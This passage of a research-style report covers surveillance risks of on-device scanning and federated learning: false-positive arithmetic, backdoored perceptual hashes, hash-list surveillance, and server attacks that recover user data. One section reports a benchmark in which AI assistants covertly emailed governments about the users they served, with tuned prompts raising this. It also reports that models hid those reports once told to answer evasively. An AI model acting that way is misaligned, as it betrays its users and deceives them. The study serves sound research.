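The prediction holds in a weaker form. Companies are more likely to obey when they depend on a country's market or its courts are weak, but public opposition, a powerful home government and a demand that would be hard to confine to one country can all strengthen a company's position. These cases can't show how much each factor matters. They are also an unusual sample, because the British order became known through a leak and the Indian one through a news report. Outsiders wouldn't know if a company quietly obeyed a secret order, so the public record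 probably makes device makers look more resistant than they are.

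## What tests show about searching on devices

A device maker that searches its customers' phones, whether by choice or because a government forces it to, needs software that can tell the targeted material from everything else. Researchers have measured how often such software makes mistakes and tested whether someone could turn a scanner for illegal images into a tool for finding a person or watching a place.

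### How a small error rate produces many wrong flags

*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that people privately exchange 4.5 billion images a day on services such as WhatsApp, Signal and iCloud. A scanner that checked them all and wrongly flagged one innocent image in a million would produce about 4,500 wrong flags a day. At one in a thousand, it would produce about 4.5 million.

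How much this matters depends on how many correct flags come with the wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of images that are illegal, *d* the share of illegal images that the scanner detects, and *f* its false positive rate, the share of innocent images that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The top line counts the correct flags and the bottom line counts all of them.

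Microsoft's scanning gives a rough value for *p*. According to the European Commission's *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025), the company scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as child sexual abuse material, or about 2.7 per million. Encrypted services may have a higher share, since offenders have a reason to prefer them. If the share is the same and the scanner detects 90 percent of illegal images, then 12,150 of the 4.5 billion images sent each day would be illegal, and the scanner would find 10,935 of them.

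| False positive rate | Wrong flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | One every 11 days | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 4,500 | 71% |
| 1 in a thousand | 4.5 million | 0.24% |
| 5 in 100 | 225 million | 0.005% |

Levy and Robinson cite the first rate for PhotoDNA, from private tests in which nobody was trying to fool it. At the third rate, the scanner classifies 99.9 percent of innocent images correctly, but more than 99 percent of the images it flags are innocent.

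Apple's plan to wait for 30 matches before looking at anyone's photos would have helped only if the scanner was very accurate. At one wrong flag in a thousand, a phone with 50,000 innocent photos would produce 50 wrong flags on average and pass the 30-match threshold. Mistakes also cluster on certain people's phones. If a classifier tends to wrongly flag pictures of children in the bath, the parents of small children may each have hundreds of them.

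The formula gives a very different answer when the target is common. Suppose a scanner looks for the protest poster from the earlier example, which 30 percent of people have on their phones. If it detects 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, more than 99 percent of the people it flags would have the poster. False alarms are a good argument against scanning everyone for rare crimes, but they give little protection against a government that wants to know who holds a popular opinion.

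### What happens to the flags

German authorities already handle large numbers of flags from scanning on companies' servers. According to a Bundestag document, NCMEC passed 205,728 reports to the Federal Criminal Police Office in 2024, and the police considered 106,353 of them, about 52 percent, relevant under German criminal law. heise online's *Sexual abuse* adds that the federal police forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times. Meister (2026) writes in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the police were still receiving over 500 reports a day in June this year, about half of which described nothing criminal.

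That half is a share of the reports, not a false positive rate, which is the share of all innocent material scanned that is wrongly flagged. The innocent items scanned vastly outnumber the reports. Some of the reports in that half may also have correctly identified material that broke a company's rules or American law but not German law.

Users' appeals provide another partial measure of mistakes. The European Commission reports that Meta identified about 1.5 million items of abuse material linked to EU users in 2024. Users appealed decisions on about 76,900 items, and Meta restored about 1,800. In 2023, users appealed decisions on 254,500 items, and Meta restored about 11,600. Meta probably made more mistakes than these figures show, because someone accused of sharing child abuse images may be too frightened or ashamed to appeal. It is also hard to compare companies because they reported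 their figures in different ways.

A different kind of mistake is to refer innocent people to prosecutors after someone hijacks their social media accounts and posts abuse material. In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations for this reason, Vera Wilde of Berlin's Charité hospital writes in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, 2026). The platforms' software had detected the posts, and a prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it.

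The software apparently classified the images here correctly, but the referrals misidentified who had posted them. A lower false positive rate would not have helped. Moving the same check from the platform to the phone would not have helped either, if the report named only the account. A scanner that also identified the phone could have helped to clear the account's owner, though it would have given the police more information about everyone else it reported.

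The thirteen prosecutors who do this work in North Rhine-Westphalia completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, or more than 1,100 each. If the state's 18 million people sent their proportional share of the world's 4.5 billion private images each day, and a scanner wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce about 10,000 wrong flags a day. If these reached the prosecutors unfiltered and each flag took one minute to review, the whole team could get through about 6,000 in an eight-hour day.

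Reviewers under that kind of pressure may stop checking. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the German federal police accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography over two legal YouTube videos. The police had evidently not checked the videos, and admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked. This one case doesn't show how often the police skip the check, but it weakens the assumption that a person always corrects the software before anyone is accused.

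### Error rates for images that nobody has catalogued

Most of the very low error rates that supporters of scanning cite are for detecting copies of known images. Even these rates are hard to confirm, because independent researchers can't get the real images and have to test on substitutes. Wilde notes that nobody has published the method behind a widely quoted industry figure of one false positive in a trillion.

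Classifiers that look for new abuse images make far more mistakes. North Rhine-Westphalia's cybercrime prosecutors tested research classifiers on material that police had seized from suspects, and found false positive rates of 5 to 7 percent. The classifiers wrongly flagged pictures of flowers and babies in nappies. Their developers had accepted more false alarms so that the classifiers would miss fewer abuse images, which makes sense when police are searching a suspect's hard drive. To scan everyone's photos, the developers would choose a setting that raises fewer false alarms but misses more abuse images.

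Wilde argues that scanners for new material have a more basic problem than poor test scores. Testers can check a scanner for known images against a list that analysts have confirmed, but no such list exists for images that no one has seen. She concludes that a law can't sensibly require a scanner for new material to be accurate. Her argument seems right about how much a scanner misses, but it is less convincing about false alarms, because a tester can run the scanner on many innocent photos and count the flags without needing any abuse material.

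But the innocent photos have to resemble the ones on people's phones. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested software for spotting AI-generated images on about a million photos that appear to come from real smartphones. Cut-offs set on standard test images did not work reliably on these photos, so a laboratory error rate may be a poor guide to what a phone would flag. Most of the photos came from phones made before 2021, so it is uncertain how newer cameras affect such software.

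Published accuracy figures for small classifiers running on phones seem to be scarce. Two studies from 2025 tested related tasks, though not on phones:

- *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a nudity detector by hand on images chosen because the nudity was easy to see. Its accuracy was between 68 and 73 percent. It also missed about 12 percent of cases in a simpler set of AI-generated images.
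- *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested ways to find pictures of children, whether or not they were illegal. One method gave each picture's caption to DeepSeek-V3, a language model much too large for a phone. It found 58.8 percent of the pictures that showed a child and wrongly flagged 5.9 percent of the others.

In the second study, two thirds of the flagged pictures showed a child. However, about 17 percent of all the pictures in the test showed one. If the share had been one in a thousand, only 1 percent of the pictures flagged by the same method would have shown a child.

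### Hiding a face in an image scanner

Abelson and colleagues warned that whoever controls a scanner could change its target. Most proposed safeguards, such as the publicly verifiable lists described earlier, protect the list of hashes. Jain and colleagues instead hid a second target in the software that computes the hashes.

Modern perceptual hashes often come from a neural network. Developers train the network on edited copies of many pictures until copies of the same picture get similar hashes and different pictures get different ones.

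Jain and colleagues took a network design that had won a Facebook contest for detecting copied images and also trained it to recognise a chosen person. They trained it to give similar codes to 100 photos of that person, and different codes to photos of other people, even when two photos showed the same person. Separating the other people's photos kept the network from recognising faces in general, which would have made its second purpose easier to notice.

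The researchers trained ten networks this way, each with a different target, and ten ordinary networks for comparison. They then tested the networks on photos not used in training.

| Median result | Ordinary networks | Networks with a hidden target |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photos of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Wrong flags per million photos of other people | 5.7 | 82.7 |
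| Photos of people other than the target recognised | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The hidden purpose did not noticeably harm the official one. Results varied a good deal between targets. A single network trained to find all ten people still flagged about half of the new photos of them. Performance fell sharply when the researchers had fewer than 50 photos of a target, so the method would work better against a politician than against someone who avoids cameras.

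The list also needed at least one entry that matched each target's face, but the entry didn't have to look like the person. Jain and colleagues used pictures of dogs as stand-ins for illegal images, and altered one so that it had the target's code but still looked like the same dog. An organisation that checked every picture on the list would have found nothing wrong. Proof that several independent groups had approved the list wouldn't have helped either, because those groups would have approved what looked like an ordinary illegal image.

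The researchers also tested whether an inspector could detect the hidden target from an unusual number of wrong flags. They ran both kinds of scanner on 1.4 million ordinary pictures, using a list of a million images. Each kind wrongly flagged about 2,800 pictures per million, so the hidden target made no visible difference.

This error rate is important to the result. Levy and Robinson expect a company's moderators to notice if a scanner for abuse images starts matching pictures of cats. But at 2,800 wrong flags per million images, scanning 4.5 billion images a day would send moderators more than 12 million innocent pictures daily, and a few extra photos of one person wouldn't stand out. A hidden target would be much easier to notice if the scanner were as accurate as PhotoDNA was in its private tests.

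The hidden search would also be less precise in practice than in the experiment, where 48 percent of the photos flagged as the target showed that person, because the target's photos were much more common in the test than they would be in the world's private messages. If about one image in six shows a face, as in the 1.4 million ordinary pictures, a day's messages would contain about 765 million faces, and the network would wrongly flag about 63,000 of them. If the target appeared in 20 of that day's images, the network would correctly flag 13.

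A government could sort 63,000 pictures with ordinary face recognition on a server, so having to sort them wouldn't stop it. The phones would already have done the part that needs the most computing, narrowing billions of encrypted pictures to a number that one computer could handle.

To carry out the attack, the government would have to supply the hashing software or make the device maker alter it, get one picture onto the list, and see the flagged images. Under Apple's 2021 plan, Apple wrote the software and would have seen nothing from accounts with fewer than 30 matches. That threshold would have protected someone who had photographed the target once at a rally, though perhaps not the target's family.

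Jain and colleagues leave open the possibility that the hidden purpose could be found. An auditor who tested the scanner on photos of the target would see that it flagged them unusually often, but the auditor would first have to know who the target was.

### Watching a place through visitors' photos

In *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) altered the scanner's list, but not its software, to watch a place without installing a camera there. If a scanner flags visitors' photos, whoever receives them can see who was present and what they were doing.

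The researchers chose four tourist sites and two rooms. For the tourist sites, they collected photos from Instagram and divided them into one set for the attacker and another to represent visitors. In the rooms, one researcher filmed as the attacker and another, using a different phone, filmed as a visitor. They then searched for a limited number of codes that would together match as many of the attacker's pictures as possible.

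The researchers' list had 100,000 entries, with animal pictures standing in for illegal images. They made 5,000 of the entries (5 percent) match photos of the place they wanted to watch. As in the other experiment, the pictures behind those entries still looked like material that belonged on the list. The table shows the share of visitors' photos that the scanner flagged with Apple's hash function, NeuralHash, and with Facebook's, PDQ.

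| Place | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 40% | 18% |
| Lennon Wall, Prague | 28% | 38% |
| Stonehenge | 37% | 41% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 23% | 31% |
| First room | 57% | 29% |
| Second room | 85% | 59% |

Hooda and colleagues summarise this as a surveillance rate of more than 40 percent, but only five of the twelve results reach that level. The average is about 45 percent for NeuralHash and 36 percent for PDQ. With NeuralHash, the rate was highest for the rooms, probably because the attacker could film them thoroughly in advance. A government could do the same in a meeting hall or a courthouse.

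Changes to the scene made the attack less effective. With NeuralHash, its success rate fell by about a third under lighting that the attacker had not filmed, and by about a quarter after someone moved the furniture. It fell from 65 to 22 percent when a person filled a quarter of the picture, and to zero when the person filled more than about a third. The scanner would therefore miss many selfies, the photos that best show who was there, but would do better with wide shots of a crowd.

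The experiment also used a loose setting that let the scanner flag about 1 percent of innocent images. At 4.5 billion images a day, that rate would produce 45 million wrong flags daily, far more than any company could review. Apple's plan required codes to match exactly, so it would presumably have caught fewer of the visitors' photos.

However, a stricter setting also misses more illegal images. Hooda and colleagues found that preventing this kind of surveillance with NeuralHash would cut its detection of moderately edited illegal images from about 40 percent to 2 percent. A scanner that tolerates more variation finds more altered copies of an illegal picture, but it also finds more photos of the same room, and its designer can't freely choose to have only the first effect.

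It isn't clear how hard it would be to corrupt a real list. NCMEC alone has shared more than nine million hashes, so 5,000 false entries would be well under 0.1 percent of the total. But the attacker would have to get 5,000 altered pictures past the people who maintain the list, and repeat this for each additional place. Jain and colleagues' method needs only one picture per person, though it also requires control of the software.

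Both experiments show what a dishonest operator could do with a scanner that worked as designed. Other researchers have shown that people can often evade image scanners.

### Language models that report their users

*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used SurveilBench, a set of 330 workplace scenarios, to test whether AI assistants built on language models would report the people they worked for.

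Each scenario is a folder of eleven files from a fictional company, school or police force. In 303 scenarios, five files contain evidence of something the assistant might report. Five more contain routine material such as newsletters and expense policies, and the last is a list of contacts, including managers, government agencies and journalists. The remaining 27 scenarios contain nothing to report.

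In 90 of the scenarios, the evidence concerns serious public harm, such as a company hiding battery fires. In 105, it concerns internal matters, such as an employee using the company's computers for a personal project. The other 108, which are the most relevant to state monitoring, involve private life, including job hunting, political activity and religion.

Jeong and colleagues asked ten large models to summarise the documents and gave them tools, including email. In the first set of instructions, the researchers told the assistant to do its task according to its values and did not mention reporting. Six of the ten still reported users in some scenarios. Four did so rarely, while GLM 5.1 reported in more than 35 percent of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90 percent.

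Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed a government body about the employee in 61 percent of its runs on private matters. In 36 percent, it told a government body that the employer was spying on its staff. A state that relied on such a model to monitor people might receive complaints from it about that monitoring.

The researchers then tried to make the assistant report more. They had a second AI model rewrite the assistant's instructions over a few rounds, rewarding correct reports and penalising false ones. This cost less than $12. With the new instructions, nine of the ten models reported in 75 to 97 percent of the scenarios that contained something to report. The exception, GPT 5.4 mini, stayed below 20 percent. The researchers had developed the instructions on only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same text worked on models from several companies without adjustment.

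Most models sent no false reports in the 27 innocent scenarios, and the rest sent them in fewer than 10 percent. This is the least convincing part of the results, because the researchers had used the same scenarios to develop the instructions. Twenty-seven scenarios are also too few to support claims about a whole population. A model that wrongly reported 10 percent of innocent people would have about a 6 percent chance of making no mistakes in 27 scenarios.

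Suppose an assistant on 50 million phones looked for people organising an illegal strike, and one owner in 10,000 was doing so. If it detected 75 percent of them and wrongly reported 1 percent of everyone else, the government would receive 3,750 correct reports and about 500,000 wrong ones. The government would need a much lower error rate before it could rely on the reports, and SurveilBench can't show whether any model achieves that.

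The assistant's job is also easier in the scenarios than it would be on a phone, because half of the ordinary documents in each reportable folder concern the same problem. A real phone may hold years of messages with only a few relevant lines. An AI model wrote all the documents, and they contain no photos or recordings. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that real workspaces are more varied and that assistants differ in design.

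SurveilBench does not test phone-sized models. GPT 5.4 mini, the only tested model sold as a small version, reported least, but one result is not enough to conclude that small models are worse at this task, and its maker's safety training may explain the difference. Phones may not need small models for the task, because Apple already sends its servers requests that involve using other programs. An assistant that reads the phone's screen may therefore do its reasoning with a much larger model.

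The study's setting also differs from that of a personal phone. In the study, an organisation manages the device, installs the assistant and writes its instructions, and the user can't turn it off, much like on a work laptop or school tablet. On a personal phone, the device maker writes the instructions, so a government would need the maker's cooperation or a way to compel it. The change could then be a few paragraphs of text rather than a new scanner.

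Sending a report by email lowered the quality of the summary by less than two points out of 100, so the phone's owner would have little reason to suspect anything. Jeong and colleagues also asked four of the models directly whether they had contacted anyone. All four answered truthfully every time until the researchers added an instruction to answer evasively. After that, the models admitted to fewer than 10 percent of their reports.

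## Whether federated training keeps data from companies and states

In federated learning, a phone trains a shared model on its owner's data and sends back the changes to the model instead of the data. Google uses this method for its keyboard app, Gboard, so that the app can learn from what people type without the company reading it. But the changes depend on what people typed, and whoever receives them can sometimes work out the text from them.

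### One round of federated averaging

Most federated systems use a method that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google. One round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random group of phones and sends each one the current model.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data, usually in several small steps.
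3. Each phone sends its changed model back.
4. The server averages the phones' models, giving more weight to phones with more data, and uses the result in the next round.

The average is

*w*new = Σ (*n*k / *n*) *w*k

where *w*k is the model from phone *k*, *n*k is the number of examples that phone trained on, and *n* is the total for all phones in the round. Suppose one phone with 100 examples sets a parameter to 0.5, and another with 300 examples sets it to 0.7. The new value is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.65.

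McMahan and colleagues argued that the update a phone sends can't contain more information than the data used to compute it, and usually contains much less. But they wrote that federated training still requires "some trust of the server". For instance, in a very simple model with one parameter for each word, the parameters that change can show exactly which words the phone's owner typed.

### Working backwards from a change

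When a phone trains a model, it computes a gradient, which gives the effect that a small change in each parameter would have on the model's error. The phone then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant called the bias:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

Let *e* be the rate at which the model's error changes with this output. The gradient for each weight is *e* times that weight's input, and the gradient for the bias is *e*. Anyone who has both gradients can recover the input by dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's, as Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) explain in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*.

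Suppose the input is (3, 5) and *e* is 0.2. The weight gradients are then (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. The server can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to get (3, 5), the original input. If those numbers are pixel brightnesses, the server has recovered part of a photo.

Phones usually train on batches of examples and average the gradients, which makes the inputs harder to recover. If the batch also contains the input (1, 1) with an *e* of 0.4, the average weight gradients are (0.5, 0.7) and the average bias gradient is 0.3. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives about (1.7, 2.3), which matches neither input.

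Batches don't always hide the data, because many neurons switch off when their output would be negative. An example that leaves a neuron off adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch switches the neuron on, the division returns that example exactly. With batches of 100 and an unaltered model, Boenisch and colleagues recovered about 22 percent of photos from ImageNet, a standard collection, and 25 percent of film reviews.

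Repeated training steps also make it much harder to separate the examples, according to *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025). The model changes after each step, so the next gradient comes from a slightly different model, and the server sees only the combined change.

However, if the same example is the only one to switch on a neuron at every step, that neuron's gradient is a multiple of the example each time, and so is the sum of those gradients. In a test with a model altered to leak data, Boenisch and colleagues recovered 58 percent of pictures after one pass through the phone's data and 62 percent after five. The model was a fully connected network, in which each neuron receives every input. But in convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, extra passes made the recovered pictures worse.

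### Hiding one phone's change in a sum

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of many phones' changes but not any single phone's change. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its change and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A and B share the mask 10, A and C share 3, and B and C share 6. If the first phone named in each pair adds the mask, A sends its change plus 13, B sends its change minus 4, and C sends its change minus 9. The masks cancel when the server adds the three numbers, which leaves the sum of the real changes.

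| Phone | Its change | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10 and +3 | 17 |
| B | 7 | −10 and +6 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −3 and −6 | −7 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The server receives 17, 3 and −7, and can work out only that the changes add up to 13. Real systems mask every parameter and use such a large range of numbers that each message looks random. According to *OLYMPIA* (2023), the phones compute the masks from each other's public keys, so they never have to send the masks.

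If a phone loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel. The phones therefore share pieces of their secrets in advance, using the same kind of secret sharing that Apple planned for its photo vouchers. The remaining phones can then help the server remove the missing phone's masks.

A dishonest server could falsely report that a phone had dropped out, and ask the other phones to help unmask the change that phone had already sent. *FederBoost* (2020) describes the defence, in which each phone also adds a mask of its own, and the other phones will help remove either that mask or the paired ones, but never both for the same phone.

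The original protocol scales poorly because every phone shares a mask with every other. A round with 1,000 phones needs 499,500 pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version that needs fewer pairs because each phone shares masks with only some of the others.

Secure aggregation doesn't protect the sum of a group's model changes. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that a dishonest server can still learn general features of the group's data from that sum.

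### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy adds noise so that a published result reveals little about whether any one person's data went into it. A parameter called epsilon, written ε, sets the limit:

P(result with your data) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without your data)

The *e* in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0, the result reveals nothing about you. If ε is 1, your data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Many practical systems also allow a very small chance of exceeding the limit.

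If the police think there is a 50 percent chance that someone's data contains a certain phrase, a result with an ε of 1 can raise that to at most 73 percent. If they started at one in 10,000, it can rise to at most about 2.7 in 10,000. But the ε values can add up when a company publishes more results about the same people. Ten results with an ε of 1 can together have an ε of 10, which guarantees very little protection because it allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 22,000.

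It also matters who adds the noise. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, compare three arrangements:

- In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise. This protects people from anyone who later studies the model, but not from the server.
- In local differential privacy, each phone adds enough noise to protect its owner from everyone. This usually makes the model noticeably worse.
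- In distributed differential privacy, each phone adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation hides its change until the shares have combined.

When 100 phones use the distributed method, each adds about a tenth of the noise it would need on its own. Each phone's owner therefore relies on the other 99 phones to be genuine and to add their shares.

### What a dishonest server can do

A server that breaks the rules can alter the model to make it leak more, rather than learning only from the changes it happens to receive. In their 2021 paper, Boenisch and colleagues did this with "trap weights", which make each neuron switch on rarely. They set half of a neuron's weights to negative values and the rest to positive values of slightly smaller magnitude. When a neuron switches on, it is then more likely to be responding to a single example, which the server can recover by division.

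Averaging many phones' changes largely defeats this attack. In a test on handwritten digits, averaging 20 batches cut the share of recovered pictures from 54 to 2 percent. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of many phones' changes, which should protect people, but researchers have found two ways around it.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends a working model to the target's phone and sends every other phone a model whose neurons never switch on. The other phones return changes of zero, so the sum the server receives is the target's change, however many phones take part.

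Boenisch and colleagues' 2023 attack instead fills the round with fake devices that the server controls. These devices send zeros and add no noise, so only the target's own small share of noise protects its change. Google researchers had already put 189 fake devices into Gboard's real training system for a research project, so a large company could feasibly carry out such an attack.

Pasquini and colleagues also designed a less conspicuous attack that checks whether the target's phone trained on a particular picture. The server adjusts the model so that two of its parameters change only if the phone trains on that picture. It then prevents those two parameters from changing on everyone else's phones, while the rest of the model trains normally.

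| Attack | What the server needs | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trap weights | Control of the model, a suitable type of network and access to one phone's change | Recovered 46% of ImageNet photos and 65% of film reviews exactly, from batches of 100 |
| Models that produce no change | The ability to send phones different models | Isolated the target's change, whatever the number of phones |
| Search for one picture | The same ability and a collection of similar pictures | About 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 pictures |
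| Fake devices | Control of the model and the choice of participants | Separated 87% of the target's examples when the other 49 participants were fake |

The examples in the last row still contained noise, though averaging repeated copies could remove some of it. Having more genuine participants did a lot to protect the target's data. The server could separate only 40 percent of the target's examples when ten of the 50 devices were real, and none when 40 were real.

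The search for one picture is the most useful of these attacks for police who already have a suspect. It could show whether the suspect's phone had trained on a certain protest poster, without anyone seizing the phone. In tests it always detected the picture, although similar pictures sometimes caused false matches. But it can search only the data that an app uses for training, so a keyboard that trains on typed text would reveal nothing about its owner's photos.

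### Would the phones notice?

Phones that receive a model with dead neurons could detect that training changes nothing and send no update. The target can't detect the dead neurons in other phones' models, because its own model works. The search for one picture is much harder to detect because it interferes with less than 0.001% of the model's parameters.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest having phones compare the models they receive. However, phones normally communicate through the server, which could forge their messages, so the phones would also need to sign them.

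Wang and Li argue that attacks by dishonest servers can't be both effective and hard to detect in realistic systems. Some attacks add a layer to the model, which standard software on the phone rejects or ignores. Others leave unusual patterns in the weights. The stealthiest attack they studied works best with a single training step and a technique called batch normalisation, which federated systems often avoid. Wang and Li also propose a simple check that a phone could run on each model before training.

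Later attacks have overcome some of these limits but not all. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered all 2,048 records that one participant held, using a data set about people's incomes, in 11 rounds. Their server divides the records into narrower and narrower groups until each contains one record. Earlier attacks often mixed records together without the attacker knowing, but with this one the attacker can prove mathematically that a real record has been isolated, which an investigator would value.

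Diana and colleagues used a fully connected network and one training step per round in this test, and left tests against privacy defences for later work. They also assumed that participants would not inspect the model, so their results don't refute Wang and Li's claim that phones could detect such attacks.

A check on the phone helps only if the server's operator can't disable it. Google writes Gboard and runs the server that trains its models, so a government that could order Google to alter the model could also try to make Google remove the check from the app. Outside researchers would then have to notice the change.

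*FedCVESA* (2026) shows that a server could extract training data from a phone if the phone accepted new training instructions. The attack adds a training objective on the target's phone that gradually writes chosen training data into the model's parameters. The server then reads the data back from the shared model.

### Attacks by someone who joins the training

A state may not need the company's help. Participants receive the updated model after each round, so a government could enrol its own phone and study how the model changes.

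Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered other participants' exact sentences. The attacker subtracts its own contribution from the average change to the model, works out which words the others used, and builds candidate sentences from them. It then checks whether each candidate would have produced part of the change. Subtracting the effect of confirmed sentences can reveal others that they had obscured.

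In one test, four other participants each trained on 32 short film-review extracts. The attacker recovered 51 of the 128 sentences on its first pass and 100 by the end. The attack still recovered up to 80.2 percent of the sentences exactly when the combined text contained up to four times as many words and word fragments as the width of the model's internal layers. Secure aggregation would not have helped, because the attacker used only the average of the participants' updates.

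This attack has serious limits. Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tested stopped it from recovering any text exactly, and so did combining enough text from enough participants. It works fully only on one family of language models. The attacker also doesn't learn whose phone a sentence came from, unless the sentence contains identifying details.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes a more active attack, in which one participant trains on text designed to make the shared model reveal other people's secrets. With nine honest participants, the attacker extracted between 83 and 100 percent of the 100 secrets it sought. Popular phone apps can include far more participants, so both results are more worrying for a few hospitals or banks that train a model together than for a keyboard with millions of users.

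### Google's move to sealed servers

Google has been changing its system so that people have to trust the company less. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a design in which phones upload encrypted messages that only approved programs running on sealed servers can decrypt. The phone approves the list of permitted programs before it sends anything.

Google first described a use of this design in March 2025, in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025), which explains how the company could learn new words that many people were typing. Federated analytics applies the idea behind federated training to statistics instead of model training. InfoQ (2025) reports that the server adds noise before it identifies common words, and that a public log records the software so that outsiders can audit it.

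*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) extended the method to how people use AI features on their phones. The sealed servers run a language model that sorts the uploaded material into topics, and Google receives only noisy totals. Slides published in June 2026 by USENIX, a computing association, give an ε of 1 per user for finding the topics and a maximum batch size of about 100,000 inputs.

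Gboard's training now uses sealed servers too. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new system trains more accurate models with a smaller ε. Outsiders can also verify that the server adds the noise needed for central differential privacy, which they could not do with Google's earlier systems for federated training.

These systems partly reverse the original promise of federated learning, because encrypted data now leaves the phone. Its protection depends on a rule about which programs may decrypt it. sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) quotes Google's assurance that "no human can access data from individual devices", and explains that the keys never leave the sealed hardware. To comply with a secret order to run a different program, Google would therefore have to publish the program, defeat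 the hardware's protections or change the software on people's phones.

### What a state could order

Most of the attacks require the attacker to control the model, the server or the group of participants. In a system like Gboard's, one company controls all three, and a government could try to order it to change any of them.

| What changes | Who can change it | What a state could learn | Who might notice |
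|---|---|---|---|
| The model sent to one person | The company that runs the training | Some of the data that person's phone trains on | The phone, if it checks the model |
| The other participants | The same company | One person's change to the model | Probably nobody, because phones can't tell whether the others are genuine |
| The server's program | The same company | Individual changes or uploaded data, if nothing else protects them | Outsiders, if phones accept only publicly logged programs |
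| The app on the phone | The app's developer or the device maker | Anything the app can read | Researchers who inspect the app |
| One more ordinary participant | The state itself | Some of the other participants' text, if the group is small | Probably nobody |

Strict identity checks would make fake devices harder to add, but if the company also runs the checks, it can approve its own fakes. Boenisch and colleagues cite research finding that a change to a company's software typically needs approval from only two or three employees, and warn that such a group could carry out the attack on its own.

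A government that can give the company orders would often find it easier to demand an update that makes the keyboard send everything its owner types than to have a model altered to recover part of that typing. Altering the model would be harder to detect, because the app itself would not change and researchers who took it apart would find nothing new.

Researchers carried out all of these attacks in experiments, mostly on public data sets. The experiments show what a government could do with a company's cooperation, but not whether any police force or intelligence agency has used federated methods.

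### Learning about one person and learning about everyone

Secure aggregation and differential privacy protect individuals, but companies use them to learn about groups. Suppose a city has 50,000 phones and a government wants to know how many of their owners have typed the name of a banned strike. If a trusted server adds the standard amount of noise for an ε of 1, the count will be wrong by fewer than three people 95 percent of the time.

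Local differential privacy adds far more noise, but the total is still useful. To get the same ε, each phone would give the true yes-or-no answer 73 percent of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The typical error in the city's total would be about 215 people, or less than half a percent of the phones.

A government could use such totals to decide where to send police, which website to block or which new slang word to add to a censorship list. It could also draw conclusions about individuals. If 90 percent of the phones in a village contain a banned song, the police can suspect everyone who lives there. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the total would have been almost the same without any one villager's phone.

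In May 2026 Google announced a system that combines secure aggregation with sealed servers. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* says the system gives the company only anonymous information about a population. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), Google uses it to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android component that checks content on the phone, detects threats. This supports Veale's argument that whoever chooses the question gains power even if nobody's data leaves their phone. It also complicates the idea that an on-device check is private if it reports to nobody.

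Google has a good reason to collect these figures, since it can't otherwise tell how often its classifiers work. The system could still fail Muffett's strict test, because some record of what the check found leaves the phone, even though Google sees only totals. A government that changed what the classifier looked for could use the same totals to learn how common a banned symbol was, but the police would need another method to find out who had it.

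## What states have already put on phones

Researchers carried out the attacks on federated training in experiments, but several governments have already put monitoring software on people's phones or pressed companies to do so. Spyware reaches a limited number of chosen targets, whereas this software could reach millions because it came with the phone or with an app that people needed or felt pressure to install. Most of it follows simple rules on the phone or sends data to a server, and AI plays a small part at most.

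### Russia's Max messenger

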